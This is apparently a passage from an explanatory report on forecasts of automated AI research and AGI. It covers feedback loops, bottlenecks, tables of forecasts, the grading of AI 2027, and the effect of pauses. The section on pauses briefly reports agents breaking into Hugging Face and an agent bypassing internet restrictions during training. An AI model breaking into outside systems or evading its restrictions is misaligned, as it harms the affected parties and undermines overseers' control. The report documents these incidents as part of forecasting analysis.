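Returns may not stay that high. AI will probably help most with problems where results are quick to check, such as making models cheaper to run, and less with designing new architectures. If two processes each use half the compute in a training run and AI makes one of them ten times as efficient, the run needs 55% of the original compute, a 1.8-fold gain. Further improvements to that process can't raise the total gain above twofold. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect growth spurts, in which progress accelerates until the parts that AI can't improve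 slow it down.

A shortage of compute for experiments could also limit how much AI speeds up its own development. By one estimate, OpenAI used about 90% of its research and development compute in 2024 for experiments and 10% for final training runs. A company with a million AI researchers but the same number of chips would have far more ideas than it could test. Better judgement about which experiments to run would help, but nobody knows how far it can replace compute. An attempt to estimate this from changes in the relative prices of labour and compute was inconclusive.

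According to Chan and colleagues, the limited data suggest that better software alone can't produce an explosion if experiments have to grow in proportion to frontier training runs. It's unclear whether they have to. AI companies could find out by randomly giving some teams more staff and others more compute, though this would be expensive. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both.

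METR saw no evidence that algorithms, compute or data would seriously limit Anthropic's progress over the next 12 months. It wasn't confident in this, because its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it received more information, and Anthropic redacted its analysis of them. Even if METR is right, a year without a serious bottleneck is too short to show that the feedback will keep compounding.

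### The effect on dates

The table shows what these views imply for two hypothetical milestones. At the pace of March 2024 to October 2025, one would be reached a year after November 2026 and the other four years after.

| Pace of progress from November 2026 | One-year milestone | Four-year milestone |
|---|---|---|
| Same as before October 2025 | November 2027 | November 2030 |
| 1.3 times as fast (low end of METR's range) | August 2027 | December 2029 |
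| 1.4 times as fast (Ord) | August 2027 | September 2029 |
| 1.9 times as fast (METR's benchmark estimate) | May 2027 | December 2028 |
| 3 times as fast (high end of METR's range) | March 2027 | March 2028 |
| 1.9 times as fast for a year, then the old pace | May 2027 | December 2029 |
| 1.9 times as fast at first, with the pace doubling every year | April 2027 | March 2028 |

A compounding speedup (last row) brings the nearer milestone only about a month earlier than a constant 1.9-fold speedup does, but it brings the four-year milestone more than nine months earlier. A forecast for 2027 therefore depends mostly on how fast progress is now and how much work remains. Whether the acceleration sustains itself matters more for forecasts of later years.

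The strength of the loop also affects what would happen if growth in compute slowed. At a strength of 0.6, AI progress would slow too, delaying the later milestones. At a strength above 1, better software could keep progress accelerating even if the supply of chips stopped growing.

Some researchers now expect superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, much sooner than they did. Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, according to thezvi. He now says METR's report makes superintelligence within one to two years much more likely. Shlegeris puts the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three. These forecasts assume much more than METR measured, which was limited to well-specified tasks at one company.

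Forecasters also risk counting the speedup twice. The 1.9-fold figure compares Anthropic's recent pace with its pace before October 2025, so it makes sense to apply it only to a trend that ends around then. METR's original suite gave a doubling time of 109 days for models released from 2024 to November 2025. If time horizons had since sped up as much as Anthropic's benchmark scores, the doubling time would have fallen to about 57 days. METR's November update gave about 110 days, though it used a different set of tasks and covered only public models. Dividing that figure by 1.9 would add a speedup that public time horizons have not yet shown.

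## Published dates compared, and how earlier forecasts fared

In November 2026, published forecasts for fully automated AI research ranged from 2027 to the early 2030s, while some forecasts for AGI were around 2050. They are hard to compare because they date different milestones, and because many of those with the earliest dates assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development.

### Forecasts of automated AI research

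Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, comes closest to giving a date for autonomous frontier training. In May 2026 he gave about a 30% chance that an AI would build its own successor with no human involvement by 2027, and roughly 60% by the end of 2028, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans* (2026). If the first figure means the end of 2027, and the other 30 percentage points are spread evenly over 2028, his probability reaches 50% around the end of August 2028.

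Ajeya Cotra's milestone is nearly the same. In January she gave a 10% chance that by the end of 2026 AIs would handle all the ideas and implementation in AI research without needing humans. Some forecasters who generally expect faster progress than she does told her this seemed a bit high, according to Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026). A month later she thought 10% was about right.

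The AI Futures authors forecast when a capability will exist, but a company might choose not to use it. Lifland and colleagues think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027. Zvi Mowshowitz considers that slightly less likely than not, but writes on thezvi that he would be surprised if nothing close to such an AI existed by the end of 2028, provided nobody tries to slow down.

### Forecasts of something broader

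Paul Christiano, who helped invent the method of training chatbots on human feedback and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, gives "maybe a 1/3 chance" of superintelligence within a year if companies don't slow down (quoted in Zvi, 2026, *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*). A superintelligence could presumably run a training programme, so he should think an AI that can run one is at least as likely in that time.

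Christiano had recently changed his mind because of METR's findings and AI's performance on research tasks in mathematics and computer science. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reports that he argued AI brought a surge of mathematical advances in October that surpassed the previous decade's, and that machine learning could see something similar. He acknowledged that machine learning is messier and more limited by compute. That seems a serious difference, since a mathematician can check a proof without running an experiment on thousands of chips.

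The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how well people predict, surveys AI experts and superforecasters (people with unusually good forecasting records). In its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree AGI exists before 2100. If that happens, the median date is 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. Together, the experts' answers imply about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050.

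Under FRI's definition, however, the AI must do better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, so an AI that excelled at running training but was a mediocre lawyer wouldn't count.

As of July 2026, the public forecasting website Metaculus listed August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the "first general AI system". Sarma and colleagues note that some of the site's criteria include robotics, which a training run doesn't need. They also cite a large survey of AI researchers in which the median forecast for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047. The survey was published in 2025, but the answers date from 2023, before the first reasoning models.

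Podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects AIs to match or exceed the best human experts in every field by 2030, according to The Long Game's *Dwarkesh Patel on the World After AI’s Next Leap*.

### Company targets

OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this an internal goal in October 2025 and said the company might completely fail to meet it, according to HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră cu privire la* (2026). Forecasters can learn from a target what a company will spend money on, but its staff may consider success unlikely. Because the goal has no numerical test, OpenAI will largely decide for itself whether it has succeeded, as it did in September 2026 when it announced that it had reached the "research intern" stage.

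In March 2025, Anthropic told the US government that it expected "powerful AI", matching or exceeding Nobel Prize winners across most disciplines, to arrive in late 2026 or early 2027. In *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, Redwood Research was sceptical of this prediction and knew of no other AI company with an official date for AGI.

The table lists these alongside two forecasts from earlier sections. The last column shows how each milestone relates to running frontier training autonomously.

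| Source and date | Milestone | Date or probability | Method and conditions | Relation to autonomous training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra in Planned Obsolescence, January 2026 | AI does all AI research and development | 10% by end of 2026 | Personal estimate | Includes it |
| Clark, May 2026 | AI builds its successor without humans | 30% by 2027, 60% by end of 2028 | Personal estimate | Includes it |
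| Kwa, February 2026 | AI does over 99% of AI research and development | Late 2032 (median) | Simple model, no full automation | Includes nearly all of it |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027 | Extrapolations and judgement, no substantial deliberate slowdown | Ability to do it |
| thezvi, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 | Personal estimate | Ability to do it |
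| Chan and colleagues, September 2026 | Months-long AI research projects | Mid-2028 | METR's trend since 2024 | Part of the work |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | All white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028 | As above | Broader |
| Christiano, quoted by Zvi, November 2026 | Superintelligence | About 1/3 within a year | Personal estimate, no slowing | Broader |
| Patel in The Long Game, late 2026 | Matches the best experts in every field | By 2030 | Personal estimate | Broader |
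| Metaculus, July 2026 | Weakly general AI | August 2028 | About 1,800 forecasters | Broader |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | First general AI system | October 2032 | About 1,900 forecasters | Broader |
| FRI experts, June 2026 | AGI | 2050 (median) | Survey, if AGI arrives before 2100 | Broader |
| FRI superforecasters, June 2026 | AGI | 2047 (median) | Survey, if AGI arrives before 2100 | Broader |
| 2023 survey in Sarma and colleagues | Outperforms humans at every task | 2047 (median) | Survey of AI researchers | Broader |
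| Anthropic, March 2025 | "Powerful AI" | Late 2026 or early 2027 | Company prediction | Broader |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | Automated AI researcher, supervised by humans | March 2028 | **Company target** | Part of the work |

The dates differ partly because forecasts define the milestone differently. In the 2023 survey, the median for full automation of labour was 2116, 69 years later than the same researchers' median for machines that outperform humans at every task. Sarma and colleagues say that wording alone can move an answer by 10 to 15 years. But they also find that people in the same organisation, looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions.

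FRI surveyed its panel in April and May, before METR's study of Anthropic came out in November, so the panel's views may have changed since. The forecasters who published new dates within weeks of the study were mostly people already worried about fast progress, so their dates don't show how much other forecasters have changed their minds.

The public may also learn about automated research late. Of the 20 researchers who gave Field and colleagues a clear answer, half expected companies to keep models that can do AI research internal, and only a fifth expected a public release. A forecasting question that depends on public evidence could then resolve months after the event.

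### Grading AI 2027

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in February that progress on the quantitative measures was at roughly 65% of the pace the scenario predicted. A preliminary analysis in July, with more data, gave about 75%.

| Measure | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| 80% time horizon | Central path of the April 2025 model, at the scenario's speed | 1.04 times the predicted pace |
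| 80% time horizon | The graph on the AI 2027 website | 0.66 times the predicted pace |
| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company's valuation | $500 billion in June 2025 | $500 billion in October 2025 |

SWE-bench scores started at 72%, so models made less than a fifth of the predicted gain. The uplift from AI was also well behind the forecast, mainly because Lifland and Kokotajlo had lowered their estimate of its early-2025 level.

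The overall figure depends on how they average. Averaging by category gives 58% to 66%, and treating each prediction separately gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, though they consider this a worse indicator. The scenario goes from automated coding to superintelligence during 2027. Stretching the time since April 2025 by each pace gives these dates:

| Pace | Start of the 2027 events | End |
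|---|---|---|
| 58% | April 2028 | December 2029 |
| 65% | December 2027 | June 2029 |
| 75% | August 2027 | December 2028 |
| 84% | May 2027 | July 2028 |

At 65%, the authors moved the range to between mid-2028 and mid-2030 because they expected growth in compute and staff to slow.

After 15 months at 75% of the scenario's pace, progress was less than four months behind. That pace was faster than some of the authors expected. In the scenario, the superhuman coder arrives 23 months after publication. Lifland's own median at the time was 2030, which corresponds to a pace of about 37%, and Jurkovic's was 2028, or about 60%.

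*AI 2027* still used the earlier date, partly because moving the events to 2028 or 2029 would have taken a lot of rewriting, as Lifland explains in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*. Grading the scenario therefore doesn't directly test its authors' forecasts, and the authors also did the grading themselves.

Kokotajlo's reputation owes a lot to his 2021 forecast, *What 2026 Looks Like*. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* (2025) calls it remarkably accurate but lists some misses. The US restricted chip exports to China in late 2022, not mid-2024 as forecast, AI beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2022, not 2025, and the expected rise in AI propaganda didn't happen. Scott Alexander, who wrote the review, also co-wrote AI 2027, so he isn't a neutral judge.

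### Forecasts that events overtook

Cotra's January forecast looked wrong within weeks. She had predicted that the best 50% time horizon at the end of 2026 would be 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40. When she made the forecast, the best model had a horizon of about five hours, but in February METR estimated 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6.

Planned Obsolescence supplements that noisy estimate with results on individual tasks. METR's suite had 19 software tasks that would take people more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. Cotra found it implausible that agents would still fail half of 24-hour tasks after ten more months, so she raised her guess to over 100 hours.

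Her choice of trend explains most of the miss. Going from five hours to 24 in 13 months requires a doubling about every six months, close to the trend since 2019. Later in January, METR published doubling times of 131 and 89 days, which would have given about 42 and 115 hours, both above her 80th percentile. All these horizons are too long for METR's suite to measure, so we can't use it to tell which trend was right.

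Cotra also doubts that very long horizons mean much. People usually split a project of several months into smaller pieces, so agents that can reliably do two-week tasks might manage much larger projects by dividing the work among themselves. She expects this to work only partly, because splitting up a six-month project well could itself take two months.

Others also expected slower progress. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) concluded that fully automating AI research before 2028 would probably require a large breakthrough that broke the existing trend. An AI risk expert quoted by HotNews.ro said that by early 2026 many forecasters were moving their dates later because they had realised how uneven AI performance is. *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る* (一色, 2026) gives the AI Futures Model's typical dates that winter as May 2031 for the automated coder and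 July 2034 for superintelligence.

In August, Lifland and colleagues said better evidence had made them somewhat more confident. Less than three months later, METR's report on Anthropic surprised them. METR's team hadn't expected much acceleration either, according to thezvi.

FRI acknowledges a similar problem with its panel in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026), reporting that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. This is a reason to expect the panel's dates to move earlier, but its AGI date may not be wrong by the same amount, since that date also depends on every other white-collar occupation.

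Some forecasts predicted faster progress than occurred. Respondents to a 2025 forecasting survey expected a SWE-bench Verified score of 88% by the end of the year, but the actual score was 81%. They also underestimated AI companies' combined revenue by about half. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, predicted in March 2025 that AI would write 90% of code within three to six months. He later said this had happened at Anthropic but not elsewhere. Zvi (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*, considers the prediction clearly wrong. Anthropic's prediction of powerful AI has only a few months left to come true, and METR's finding that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training suggests that this prediction will probably fail too.

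### Why good benchmark forecasts are weak evidence

Someone who predicts benchmark scores accurately still has to guess what score or time horizon an AI needs before it can replace researchers. Two forecasters could agree on every score for the next two years but predict automation dates five years apart, and the actual scores would support both forecasts equally.

AI 2027 shows how far benchmarks and automation can diverge. In early 2026, time horizons were almost exactly on the model's central path, but uplift was far behind it. By November, the authors thought AI's contribution to progress was ahead of the scenario. Time horizons had not predicted either the early lag or the later change.

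A forecast that gets METR's time horizon exactly right could still be badly wrong about other kinds of software task. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* reports that 50% horizons on tasks that are easy and cheap to check now seem about 20 times as long as on METR's suite. Its author had expected a factor of four. At a doubling time of 131 days, that fivefold underestimate amounts to about ten months of progress. On randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies, the author thinks horizons are a half to a third as long as METR's.

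Ten correct benchmark predictions may also reflect only one good guess about the general pace of progress, because scores on different tests tend to rise together. Nobody has a track record at predicting automated research, because it hasn't happened yet. Sarma and colleagues name the lack of resolved forecasts as a central weakness of the field.

Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary forecasting questions. But when FRI tested AIs about a year earlier on conditional questions, which ask what would happen if something else happened first, they did significantly worse. Many automation forecasts are conditional in this way.

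### The effect of pauses

Several companies slowed down in 2026. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, OpenAI paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks and delayed its largest planned run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). In September an agent got around internet restrictions during training. OpenAI then said it would pause all other training, evaluation and tool-using work with its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). Anthropic paused riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks.

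These pauses probably had little effect on the dates. METR found that the pace of Anthropic's progress nearly doubled over a period that included its pause. OpenAI's researchers used agents heavily in October, so its September pause either ended quickly or covered only the newest models.

A longer pause could delay progress much more. Suppose a milestone is a year away. If every company stops completely for six months, it arrives in 18 months. If only the leader stops and a rival two months behind continues, it arrives in 14. Working at half speed for a year has the same effect as a six-month stop. The delay also depends on what is paused. Companies that stop training but keep doing research can use the improvements in their next run. A ban on tool-using agents also slows the research those agents were speeding up.

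Readers who want an actual date therefore have to adjust the forecasts that assume full speed. Christiano's one-in-three chance of superintelligence within the year would fall to 20% if there were a 40% chance of a slowdown large enough to rule it out. The FRI and Metaculus dates don't need adjustment, because their forecasters could allow for pauses. This difference may explain part of the gap between 2027 and the later dates.

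Forecasts can also change whether a slowdown happens. Lifland and colleagues used their 2027 date to argue for an industry-wide pause. *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano, 2026) reproduces the lectures in which Christiano explained his views and called for slowing down. If companies follow that advice and no superhuman AI researcher appears in 2027, nobody will know whether the forecast was right.
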